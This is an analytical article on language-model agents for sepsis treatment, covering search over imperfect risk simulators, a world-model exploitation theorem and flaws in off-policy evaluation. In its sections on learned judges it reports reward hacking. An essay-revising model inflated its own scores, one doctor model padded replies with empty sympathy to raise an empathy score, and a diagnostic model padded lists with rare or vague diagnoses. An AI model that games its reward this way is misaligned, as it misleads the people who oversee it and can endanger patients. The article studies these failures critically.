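Suppose a loop scores $N$ candidates, and every one of them would leave the patient with the same 20 percent risk of death. The model's predictions scatter around that figure with independent, normally distributed errors, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points. Each prediction is right on average, but the lowest one is not. On average it falls below the truth by

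$$\sigma\, e_N,$$

where $e_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for eight draws and 2.51 for 100. The winner of eight therefore looks 2.8 points better than it is, and the winner of 100 looks 5.0 points better. In the second case the doctor reads a predicted risk of 15 percent for a patient whose risk is 20.

SepsisAgent can examine up to nine of its 25 actions at each decision. It does not have to choose the action with the lowest predicted risk, but if it always did, errors like these would produce an exaggeration of 3.0 points with nine candidates and 3.9 with all 25. CLARITY does choose the candidate with the lowest predicted risk, and it pools candidates from all its rounds, so each extra round raises $N$.

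The choice itself harms nobody in this example, because the treatments are equally good. If the treatments differ, searching helps. Suppose the true risks vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the errors still have a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner of eight then looks 3.2 points better than the average candidate and is actually 0.6 points better. The winner of 100 looks 5.6 points better and is actually 1.1 points better. Only a fifth of the apparent gain is real, but the real gain still grows with $N$.

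That result depends on the model being equally unreliable about every candidate. Suppose instead that one candidate in 20 is a treatment doctors rarely gave to such patients, so the model has to extrapolate and its errors on that treatment have a standard deviation of 6 points. Suppose also that each of these treatments leaves the patient's risk 3 points higher than the others would, and that the others are all equally good.

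| Candidates scored | Poorly supported among them | Chance that a poorly supported one wins | Average added risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, drawn at random | 5% chance | 5% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1 | 14% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 39% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 94% | 2.8 |

In this case, more searching makes the patient worse off, and a loop that scores 100 candidates does worse than one that picks at random. This happens because poorly supported candidates are worse treatments but are more likely to get very high scores by mistake. An ordinary candidate's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, so its score is at least 5 points too high only 0.6 percent of the time. A poorly supported candidate is actually 3 points worse, so it needs an error of at least 8 points to score as high. Its error has a standard deviation of 6 points, so this happens 9 percent of the time.

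SepsisAgent never scores 1,000 candidates for one decision, but its training used thousands of simulated courses of treatment. The bottom of the table may therefore apply more to its training than to its use.

### Errors that candidates share

The errors so far were independent. If any two candidates' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the winner's average exaggeration, measured against the other candidates, shrinks to

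$$\sigma\, e_N \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected error in the winner's score halves, to 1.4 points for eight candidates and 2.5 for 100. Error shared by all the candidates moves every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which one wins, though it still affects the risk estimate the doctor reads.

An error shared by only some of the candidates is more dangerous. If the model rates every high dose 4 points too favourably, the loop will tend to choose high doses for one patient after another, whereas chance errors vary in direction from patient to patient. Running the loop ten times and checking that the runs agree would not help, because all ten would use the same model and could share its mistake.

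Some of the error may come from the simulator's randomness. SepsisAgent's simulator draws its forecasts from a probability distribution, which may be why the 76-year-old man's simulated lactate came out higher than the forecast for the same dose. A loop that kept the best of several such draws would favor treatments whose draws were good by chance. MeWM reduces this problem by averaging the risk over several generated scans for each treatment, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the scans share.

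### What the exploitation theorem proves

A more accurate model would shrink all these numbers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, examines whether greater accuracy could eliminate the problem. The paper studies *policies*, which are rules for a whole course of treatment. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each treatment in each patient state. Its value $J_T(\pi)$ is the average total reward it would earn if patients responded as the model $T$ describes, with later rewards counting for less.

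Let $T$ be reality and $T'$ the learned model. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

$\pi$ is actually better, but the learned model ranks $\pi'$ above it. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, even if no search would choose the worse policy.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, which roughly means that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose probabilities differ from it by a small enough amount. On any such set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same rating. Examples include the set of all policies, the set of all policies within some margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always make the same choice in the same state.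 The theorem therefore still applies if a designer considers only good or decisive policies.

The proof considers small changes to a policy. If the direction of fastest improvement differs between the two models for even one policy, then some small change improves that policy under one model and worsens it under the other. The policies before and after that change form the exploitable pair. The harder part is showing that if the direction is always the same under both models, they must rank all policies identically.

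This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two policies may be almost the same, and the loss from confusing them may be too small to matter. The theorem does not give the size of the loss or the probability that a search will encounter it. It also assumes a finite number of patient states, but many of SepsisAgent's 42 variables are continuous.

The theorem also does not cover a finite list of policies. Suppose a hospital allows only three fixed doses, with true risks of 20, 22 and 25 percent, and the model predicts 15, 21 and 30. The model ranks the doses correctly even though every prediction is wrong. Errors that are small compared with the gaps between the true risks will not change the ranking. The paper constructs a task with two states and three policies in which every possible model gives the same ranking, because one policy earns the full reward in both states, another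 earns it in one and the third earns nothing. It leaves the general question about finite lists open.

A single choice among 25 doses is made from a short, finite list, but a policy for a whole stay must specify an action for every patient state. With 25 actions and only ten distinct states, there are about 95 trillion policies, even counting only deterministic ones, and many of them must have nearly equal values. Reinforcement learning also adjusts a language model's probabilities in small steps, which is closer to the situation the theorem describes.

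### How far ahead a flawed model can plan

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a weaker property. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if both gaps in the definition exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so that the models disagree by a clear margin on each side. Let $\delta$ be the learned model's worst error: the largest difference, over all patient states and treatments, between the probability it gives to any set of next states and the true probability. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal beyond the tolerance can occur as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

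$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The horizon here is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. If $\gamma$ is 0.75, the horizon is four steps, although later rewards still count.

Take a tolerance of 0.5, which is half the most that one step can earn, and a worst error of 0.05. Then

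$$H = \frac{1.5 + \sqrt{0.25 + 40}}{2} \approx 3.9 \text{ steps}.$$

At four hours a step, as in SepsisAgent, that is about 16 hours. With the same tolerance, other errors give these horizons:

| Worst error $\delta$ | Safe horizon (steps) | At 4 hours a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.8 | 31 hours |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 16 hours |
| 0.20 | 2.4 | 9 hours |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 7 hours |

To plan 48 hours ahead, the worst error would have to be below 0.4 percent. Cutting the error from 0.05 to 0.0125 slightly less than doubles the planning horizon.

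The most demanding assumption is that $\delta$ is the simulator's maximum error. A simulator that is off by 0.05 for common doses and by 0.5 for one rare dose therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table. Nobody can measure the error for treatments missing from the records, so a hospital would have to assume a value for $\delta$ to calculate its own safe horizon.

The guarantee also rules out only cases in which the learned model rates the worse policy as better by more than 0.5 when it is actually worse by more than 0.5. If the model rates the worse policy as only slightly better, the real loss can exceed the 0.5 tolerance. The inequality behind the formula caps that loss at twice the tolerance, or 1 in this example.

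With an error of a few percent per step, which would look respectable in an accuracy test, the formula's guarantee no longer holds after less than a day. This doesn't show that planning sepsis treatment beyond 16 hours is unsafe. The formula is exact in the sense that some pair of models fails as soon as the horizon exceeds the limit, but a particular simulator might do much better. SepsisAgent's published reward also has no discount factor, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

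### What a language model adds to the search

Drawing candidates at random finds the risk model's errors slowly. In the first example, going from eight candidates to 100 added only 2.2 points of luck. A language model that reads the earlier scores, as in LEON and CLARITY, can find errors faster. If candidates with more fluid scored well in one round, the language model can propose more of them in the next.

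A loop is supposed to find good treatments by using earlier scores to guide later proposals, but this feedback can lead it just as readily to treatments that the risk model wrongly favors. In the table of poorly supported treatments, one such treatment among 20 candidates scored best 14 percent of the time. If feedback led the language model to draw half of its 20 candidates from that group, one of them would score best about 80 percent of the time, even with the same number of candidates scored. Best-of-N selection avoids this particular problem when its candidates don't depend on earlier scores, and that limits how far its choice can drift from what the language model would have proposed without feedback.

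An ordinary optimiser returns a dose and a predicted risk, but SepsisAgent's language model also writes an explanation in clinical language. It learned to write these explanations from justifications of decisions that had already been made. A language model can probably write a fluent case for whichever treatment scores best, so the quality of the explanation is poor evidence that the score was right.

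In an early experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed that *reward hacking* can occur when a language model both revises a text and scores it. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It is similar to model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking, though not always the other way round.

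Pan and colleagues took 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy acted as author and rewrote the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave 92 sequences of essays per model.

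They then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays by the same criteria. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. Another copy of the language model marked the essays one at a time, without access to the conversation history.

The GPT-3.5 judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar marks. As the essays were rewritten, the judge's marks rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human marks fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The inflation appeared when the author and the judge had seen the same history, and it was worse with three shared rounds than with one. When they had seen different amounts of history, the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was no longer statistically significant. The copy that saw each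 essay on its own also gave marks close to the human ones, so using a language model as a judge does not by itself explain the inflation.

GPT-4 inflated its marks less, and the human marks for its later essays were rising. Both models are now several generations old, so little can be inferred about current models from the size of the effect. The finding about shared history is more useful. A risk model like SepsisAgent's simulator receives only the patient's state and the proposed treatment, so a conversation can't affect its predictions. But in SepsisAgent, the language model that proposes the candidate treatments also makes the final choice, with its earlier reasoning still in its context. Pan and colleagues' results give some reason to hand that choice to a copy of the model that hasn't been given that reasoning.

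### Medical judges gamed in training

The language model did not change during the essay experiment. Training against a learned judge applies more optimization pressure, because each high score changes the model that produced the output. Two groups building diagnostic systems have described what their models learned to do.

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to question patients and reach a diagnosis. A second copy of the base model played the patient, and a third scored each of the doctor's replies on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy. Early in training, the doctor model began to repeat sympathetic statements that contained little information, because these raised its empathy score.

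The researchers noticed this because they read about 50 high-scoring conversations every day. They adjusted the weights of the eight qualities and the penalties that override them. In the published version, a negative score for safety sets the whole reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. Otherwise the reward is a weighted average. The paper says later reviews confirmed that these measures worked, but gives no figures for how often the behaviour occurred before or after.

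The published weights reduce the incentive but don't remove it. A reply that gets full marks for safety, empathy and humility and zero for everything else, including reasoning and accuracy, still earns 0.32 out of a possible 1, because the penalty applies only to negative scores. A useful reply would earn more, so training should favour it if the model can find one and the judge can recognise it.

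How well the judge does so is uncertain. On 40 cases, Lai and colleagues compared its scores for four systems with those of two licensed physicians. They report a rank correlation above 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and describe the rankings as highly consistent. The judge and the physicians ranked the same system last, but the judge ranked GPT-5 first and the physicians ranked it third. The safety override seems to matter. Without it, the share of replies with a negative safety score rose from 0.8 to 1.8 percent, although those scores came from the same judge used in training.

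A second case comes from pathology. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a case, list up to ten possible diagnoses and request further tests. A larger language model checked whether the list included the correct diagnosis. The trained model learned to add rare diseases to every list, which raised the chance that one would be correct. It also learned to give vague diagnoses, because the checking model tended to accept broad descriptions that fitted many diseases.

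Hua and colleagues added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the case, such as a disease that the patient's sex rules out. To catch vague answers, they did not count a diagnosis as correct if it also matched most of the wrong alternatives that pathologists had considered in the original reports. They also gave a correct diagnosis a higher reward when it appeared near the top of a short list. With a plain hit-or-miss reward, the model's lists averaged 9.6 diseases, close to the limit of ten, compared with 7.4 under the final reward. The longer lists did not contain the right answer more often (62 percent of cases against 65), and the model's final diagnosis after further tests was right less often (31 percent against 38).

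In both projects, anyone who read the output could see the trick. A pathologist will notice the same rare disease at the end of every list. But when an agent exploits an error in a patient simulator, the dose it chooses looks like any other, and a reviewer who reads 50 treatment courses a day might not detect the problem.

### A judge whose revisions physicians preferred

Revising against a learned judge can also work well. *TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a treatment plan, has a judge score it, and tries again. The planner and judge use the same base model, DeepSeek-R1. The judge scores each plan on qualities such as completeness, fit to the patient and control of harm, and explains its scores. Before each new attempt, the planner reads the three best plans so far, with their scores and the judge's explanations. The loop runs for at most ten rounds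 and returns the highest-scoring of the last three plans.

The researchers took 35 cases that physicians wrote up on a public platform. Licensed experts with more than four years' experience compared three plans for each case without knowing who had written them: TheraAgent's, one that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in a single attempt, and the physician's own. They ranked TheraAgent's plan first in 23 cases, DeepSeek-R1's in nine and the physician's in three. In direct comparisons, they preferred TheraAgent's plan to the physician's in 86 percent of cases and to DeepSeek-R1's in 63 percent.

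These results suggest that plans a model revises to score well with its own judge can also score well with other judges. In one published example, TheraAgent improved on the plan that DeepSeek-R1 produced alone for a patient with both pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema. DeepSeek-R1 prescribed 600 mg a day of acetylcysteine, a drug that loosens mucus, when the dose should have been 1,800 mg, and it suggested morphine too early. TheraAgent's plan had the right dose, and it withheld antibiotics because blood tests showed no sign of inflammation.

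Two features of TheraAgent's design may have helped, though nobody has tested whether either explains the result. Its judge receives the patient's case and the current plan but not the earlier rounds, which resembles the condition in which Pan and colleagues found no significant inflation. The judge also had three expert-scored cases as examples.

The 86 percent figure is a poor measure of what revising achieved, because the single attempt, with no revising, already came first three times as often as the physicians' plans. The 63 percent figure, or 22 of 35 cases, isolates the effect of revising. If the other 13 cases were all losses, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time.

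The physicians' plans also had a disadvantage that had little to do with the quality of their medicine. Li and colleagues explain that in one case the physician focused on the main treatment and general monitoring and left out explicit criteria for each decision, as busy doctors commonly do. An expert judging completeness will mark that plan down, although the physician may well have known the criteria and applied them. TheraAgent won 71 percent of the comparisons with physicians on completeness, but only 51 percent on control of harm.

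The paper's other evidence comes mostly from automatic scoring. Plans for ten neurology cases improved over successive rounds, as scored by GPT-4.1 using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria. The scores from TheraAgent's judge correlated fairly well with these (0.71). Letting the judge consult medical guidelines lowered the HealthBench score from 52.4 to 46.0, and the researchers turned this off for the main HealthBench tests. They suspect that the guidelines, which differ between regions, did not suit an international set of questions. They may be right, but the system still scored higher on the benchmark with a check removed.

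A total score can also hide a specific danger. In Li and colleagues' example of the judge's scoring, a plan gets 2 out of 5 for control of harm but still scores 77.1 out of 100 overall because its other marks are high. Doctor-R1's override is meant to prevent this kind of averaging.

The study did not ask experts to score the plan from every round, as Pan and colleagues did with the essays, so we can't tell whether the experts' opinion kept rising with the judge's score or levelled off after the second or third attempt. The study also has no patient outcomes. Its judge scores what a plan contains, and a physician can check most of that by reading the plan, including whether the dose of acetylcysteine is a third of what it should be. She could not check a predicted risk of death this way.

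## What tests on past patient records show

It would be unethical to give patients untried doses to see how many survive, so developers of sepsis systems search past records for patients whose doctors treated them as the system would have. The results of this method, called off-policy evaluation, can depend on very few patients.

### Giving some patients more weight

A treatment rule assigns each dose a probability in each patient state. Write $\pi_e$ for the rule under test and $\pi_b$ for what doctors actually did. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe the basic method, *importance sampling*. It gives patient $n$ the weight

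$$w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

with one factor for every decision in the stay. The weight is large if the new rule would probably have made the same decisions and doctors seldom made them. It is zero if the new rule would never have given one of the doses. The average of weight times outcome, $w_n R_n$, is an estimate of how patients would fare under the new rule. That estimate is right on average but can vary wildly. *Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) accepts some bias to get a steadier figure, by dividing by the total weight:

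$$\hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

Suppose ten patients each had six decisions between a high and a low dose. At each decision, the new rule would give its preferred dose with probability 0.8, while doctors gave that dose with probability 0.4. Each decision where the doctor gave the preferred dose multiplies the statistical weight of that patient's record by 0.8/0.4, or 2, and each decision where the doctor gave the other dose multiplies it by 0.2/0.6, or one third.

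| Decisions that match | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 81% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 10.7 | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

Seven of the ten patients survived. WIS estimates that 86 percent would survive under the new rule, but the estimate would be 5 percent if the patient in the top row had died. The unweighted method, which divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight, gives an estimate of 682 percent.

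The *effective sample size* shows how serious the problem is:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

It equals the number of patients when all the weights are the same. Here it is 1.5.

Longer stays leave fewer patients who count, because the rule must agree with the doctor on every decision. If a rule always names a single dose and has an independent 60 percent chance of agreeing with the doctor on each decision, its chance of agreeing on 12 in a row is 0.2 percent. Only one or two of 725 patients would then count. With 80 percent agreement, about 50 would.

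The *doubly robust* (DR) estimate tries to get more out of the data by adding a model. Let $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ be the model's prediction of the total reward after treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat{V}(s)$ the average of those predictions over the doses the new rule might choose. The estimate works backwards from the end of each stay:

$$\hat{V}^{\text{DR}}_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat{V}^{\text{DR}}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

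Here $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for step $t$ alone, $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The formula starts from the model's prediction and corrects it by how much better or worse the recorded patient did than predicted. If the recorded state contains everything that matters, the estimate is correct when either the model or the doctors' probabilities are correct, hence the name. But an unrecorded difference in severity can make both wrong. And where doctors rarely gave the doses that the new rule prefers, most of the corrections have a weight near zero, so the estimate relies mostly on a learned model's prediction, the kind of prediction the test was supposed to check.

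All these methods also need to know how likely the doctor and the model were to choose each dose. Nobody recorded the doctor's probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate them from the patient records. Pei and colleagues point out that a language model's free-text recommendation is a sample of text with no explicit probability. They built R-LLMC to give an exact probability for each of its 25 actions. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained SepsisAgent's probabilities, although every estimate they report depends on them.

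### The AI Clinician

The best-known result of this kind comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe the AI Clinician, a system with no language model. It sorted patients into 750 states and used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database behind SepsisAgent, to learn which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor led to the best survival.

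Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and kept the one whose WIS estimate had the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Scores could range from −100, if every patient died, to +100, if every patient lived. The doctors scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician scored 84.5. A score of 84.5 implies that at most 8 percent of patients would die, whereas 16.4 percent of these patients died in hospital.

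Testing in new hospitals guards against picking a version that was the best of 500 only by luck, but not against errors that all the hospitals share, such as bias from doctors everywhere giving sicker patients more treatment.

Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on a study by Gottesman and colleagues, published a few months earlier, which showed that such a score can depend on a few untypical patients. The group trained a similar system on MIMIC-III and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

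Gottesman and colleagues then scored some clearly undesirable rules. With one weighted estimator, a rule of never giving any fluid or vasopressor scored best, ahead of the doctors and the trained system. The only patients whose care matched this rule were those who had needed no treatment, and most of them lived. A doubly robust estimator put the trained system ahead, but its score was inflated by overestimates from the model it used. Used alone, that model valued the trained system at about 70, on a scale where saving every patient was worth only about 50 unless stays also became much shorter.

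The AI Clinician paper also offered as evidence that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own system, but also for a rule that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Because sicker patients get larger doses, deaths rise with the dose. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so a large gap between the recommended and actual doses usually meant that the patient was very sick.

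Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same problem in the AI Clinician's own published figures, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 versions. They explain that a bad rule can benefit when patients die despite the best available treatment. If the rule recommends something else for those patients, their weights shrink towards zero and their deaths drop out of the rule's estimate, but still count against the doctors. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* makes the same point about a rule that withholds treatment from every critically ill patient.

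Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Their version scored well too, but it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the target for many hours.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model, trained on a small part of their data, and that one chosen patient proved nothing. That patient's doctors had tolerated a mean blood pressure of 50 for over ten hours, so the case was probably unusual. Komorowski and colleagues also argued that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave, so its good results could not come from avoiding treatment. This is a good reply to the claim that it had learned to neglect the sick.

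Komorowski and colleagues offer a weaker defence of the score. They say the no-drug rule succeeds because WIS evaluates it only on the healthiest patients. That is true, but it means the method can rank a dangerous rule above the doctors, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell when this has happened. They add that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action. Five percent is a low threshold, because when a rule always recommends a dose that doctors gave 5 percent of the time, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 20, so two matches multiply it by 400. Komorowski and colleagues themselves call off-policy evaluation very difficult and describe the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

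### Few patients, or the wrong outcome

A cautious rule can keep far more of the data. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a system for low blood pressure that advises only where doctors had treated similar patients in several different ways. Its effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice, and its WIS scores were better than current practice for all three rewards tested. However, it offers no advice on the other decisions. A large effective sample also does not remove confounding. If doctors chose between the options because of something the records omit, the estimated effect of those choices can be precise but wrong, even with hundreds of well-matched patients.

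*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of stroke, shows how an evaluation can go wrong even without importance weights. Rhee trained systems to choose drugs that prevent clots, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Importance sampling was useless because the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21 percent of the total. Rhee instead used *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a model on the records to predict the long-run reward under the new treatment rule.

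The reward was based mainly on the patient's disability three months after the stroke. Disability depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and patients with worse strokes received different treatment. So Rhee trained another model to predict disability from 743 facts about the patient before treatment, and subtracted its prediction from the reward. The adjusted reward measured how much better or worse the patient did than expected.

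| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reward | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Usual reward, final outcome adjusted for prognosis | 0.0033 | 0.13 |
| With the penalty, both parts adjusted | 0.0025 | 0.29 |

Someone who stopped at the second row would have reported a highly significant improvement. That result had passed a standard check for hidden confounding, because the check tests for unrecorded factors and this bias came from recorded severity inside the reward. The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, but Rhee puts that loss at about a quarter, which is too small to explain a drop of half or more. The adjusted figures show that the apparent evidence for the system came largely from how ill the patients already were, though they don't prove that the system is no better than doctors.

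Rhee also tested a cruder method that scores the system by its own predictions of reward. These scores were 5 to 131 times higher than the fitted estimates. The results come from one registry and may differ for other diseases. Still, SepsisAgent's reward for survival uses the same kind of unadjusted outcome, and Wu and colleagues report no adjustment for prognosis.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, treats studies of past records as an early step that can identify promising rules and discard poorly supported ones. It objects to describing a high estimated return as clinical improvement, and warns that doubly robust estimates are limited by the records they use.

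### SepsisAgent on 725 patients

Wu and colleagues tested SepsisAgent and competing methods on 725 episodes held out of training. Before training the agent, they tested whether general-purpose language models would choose better doses if they could consult the simulator. They tried three models alone, then with the simulator, then with the simulator and a short text based on the sepsis guideline. All three models have since been superseded, so the effects may differ in size with current ones.

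In the table, overdosing means giving a high dose of vasopressor to a patient whose mean pressure is already above 95 mmHg.

| | DR | WIS | Decisions within guideline (%) | Overdosing (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 94.8 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.13 | 6.59 | 80.6 | 2.18 |
| with simulator | 7.61 | 6.69 | 84.1 | 2.87 |
| with simulator and guideline | 7.31 | 5.21 | 94.0 | 1.60 |
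| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 | 96.4 | 2.58 |
| with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 93.6 | 2.60 |
| with simulator and guideline | 4.49 | 7.78 | 95.2 | 1.16 |
| o3 | 8.32 | 9.17 | 90.6 | 1.57 |
| with simulator | 8.78 | 9.98 | 92.1 | 1.72 |
| with simulator and guideline | 9.46 | 10.27 | 96.9 | 0.24 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 98.0 | 0.14 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that access to a simulator is not enough and that a model has to learn how to use it. Their safety results support this. Overdosing rose in all three models when they got the simulator, though barely in Gemini-3-Flash. When the models also got a few sentences of guideline text, overdosing fell below its starting level in all three.

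The value columns are harder to interpret. With the simulator, Gemini-3-Flash's DR score halved while its WIS score rose. Both scores are for the same model on the same episodes, so the choice of formula determines whether the simulator appears to have helped or harmed the model.

The DR scores look doubtful when roughly converted into deaths. If survival counts as +15 and death as −15, the doctors' score of 5.06 corresponds to 67 percent survival, which is the rate in the full dataset. On that scale, SepsisAgent's 10.01 corresponds to 83 percent survival, so it would have cut deaths from 33 to 17 per 100 patients just by adjusting fluids and vasopressors. The untrained Qwen model on which Wu and colleagues built SepsisAgent scored 7.79 without any simulator, which corresponds to 24 deaths per 100, nine fewer than under the doctors. Yet this small general-purpose model broke the guideline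 in 22 percent of its decisions.

The estimated death rate also depends on the choice of simulator. Wu and colleagues trained the agent again with a slightly more accurate one, which ranked a patient who died above a survivor 82 percent of the time instead of 80. That agent scored 12.06, or about ten deaths per 100. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all attempts to develop new treatments to lower sepsis deaths had failed over the previous 10 to 15 years. Given that history, an estimated reduction in deaths that goes from half to two thirds after a small change of software is more likely to reflect errors in the estimate than a real benefit.

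A further estimate in the paper, *weighted per-decision importance sampling* (WPDIS), has a different problem. It reweights the patients at each time step and adds up the results. The doctors score 10.82 on it, about twice their WIS score, although both methods should simply return the doctors' actual results when the doctors' own rule is under test. The formula in the paper suggests why. At each step it divides by the patients still in the data, not by all patients. Take two patients who both survive, one with a single step and one with two. Each earns 15 points, so the average is 15, but the formula gives

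$$\frac{15}{2} + \frac{15}{1} = 22.5.$$

SepsisAgent's score of 23.40 is well above the 15 points that a patient earns for surviving. The score may still indicate how the systems rank, but it is not a valid estimate of survival.

The printed DR formula also differs from the standard one, though this may be only a notation error. It uses the product of all the ratios up to step $t$ instead of the ratio for that step alone, so early decisions would count many times. The results tables give neither confidence intervals nor effective sample sizes, so a reader can't tell how many of the 725 patients contribute substantially to the weighted scores.

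SepsisAgent did not lead on every estimate either. WD3QNE, an earlier system without a language model, had a better WIS score (12.07 against 11.14). On 2,862 episodes from MIMIC-III, SepsisAgent led on WIS instead, while WD3QNE led on WPDIS. SepsisAgent had the best DR score in both tests. MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as the first dataset, so the second test doesn't show that the agent would do well elsewhere.

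### How much the safety scores are worth

SepsisAgent's safety results are more convincing than its value estimates, because anyone can check a decision against a fixed rule without guessing what would have happened to the patient. The untrained model stayed within the guideline in 78 percent of decisions, and the finished agent did so in 98 percent. But the training reward penalised breaches and the agent's instructions included the rules, so the result shows that the agent learned the rules it was taught.

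The unsafe-action measure is a better test because Wu and colleagues never used it in training. Besides overdosing, it counts underdosing, which means giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient whose mean pressure is below 55. SepsisAgent underdosed in 0.08 percent of decisions and doctors in 0.35 percent. But the measure overlaps with the guideline rules, which call for a vasopressor when pressure stays below 65 after fluids, so an agent trained on those rules should rarely underdose. Some of the doctors' apparent underdosing may also have been right, for example when a family had decided to stop intensive treatment.

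Overdosing is the more independent of the two measures. SepsisAgent's rate was 0.14 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for doctors and 0.24 percent for o3 with the simulator and guideline. Patients in the dataset had about 11.6 steps each, so 725 episodes contain roughly 8,400 decisions, and the three rates correspond to about 12, 16 and 20 overdoses. SepsisAgent clearly improved on the untrained model, whose rate of 2.13 percent corresponds to nearly 180 overdoses, but the counts are too small to distinguish it from doctors or o3.

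Most of this improvement came before any reinforcement learning. Unsafe actions of both kinds fell from 2.75 to 0.51 percent while the agent learned to imitate worked examples that ended in doctors' decisions. Reinforcement learning on the simulator then reduced them to 0.22 percent. Nearly all of the rise in WIS came from this last stage, when the simulator's output determined which courses of treatment counted as successful.

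### Chasing short-term gains

To find out why the simulator misled general models, Wu and colleagues looked for overdosing in a sample of 241 episodes. Four people from emergency medicine, two doctors and two with medical master's degrees, checked the failures. With the simulator, o3 overdosed in 7.1 percent of episodes, Gemini-3-Flash in 7.8 percent and GPT-4.1-mini in 10.3 percent. SepsisAgent overdosed in two episodes, or 0.8 percent.

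The general models tended to test several doses in the simulator and choose a stronger one because it was predicted to raise blood pressure within four hours. They gave too little weight to what the extra drug or fluid might do over the following days. The simulator's design encourages this because its output covers only vital signs and laboratory values for the next four hours, which leaves out any later harm. Komorowski and colleagues described the same tendency in people in 2019, writing that senior doctors often have to remind junior ones that making the numbers look good may not be the best treatment.

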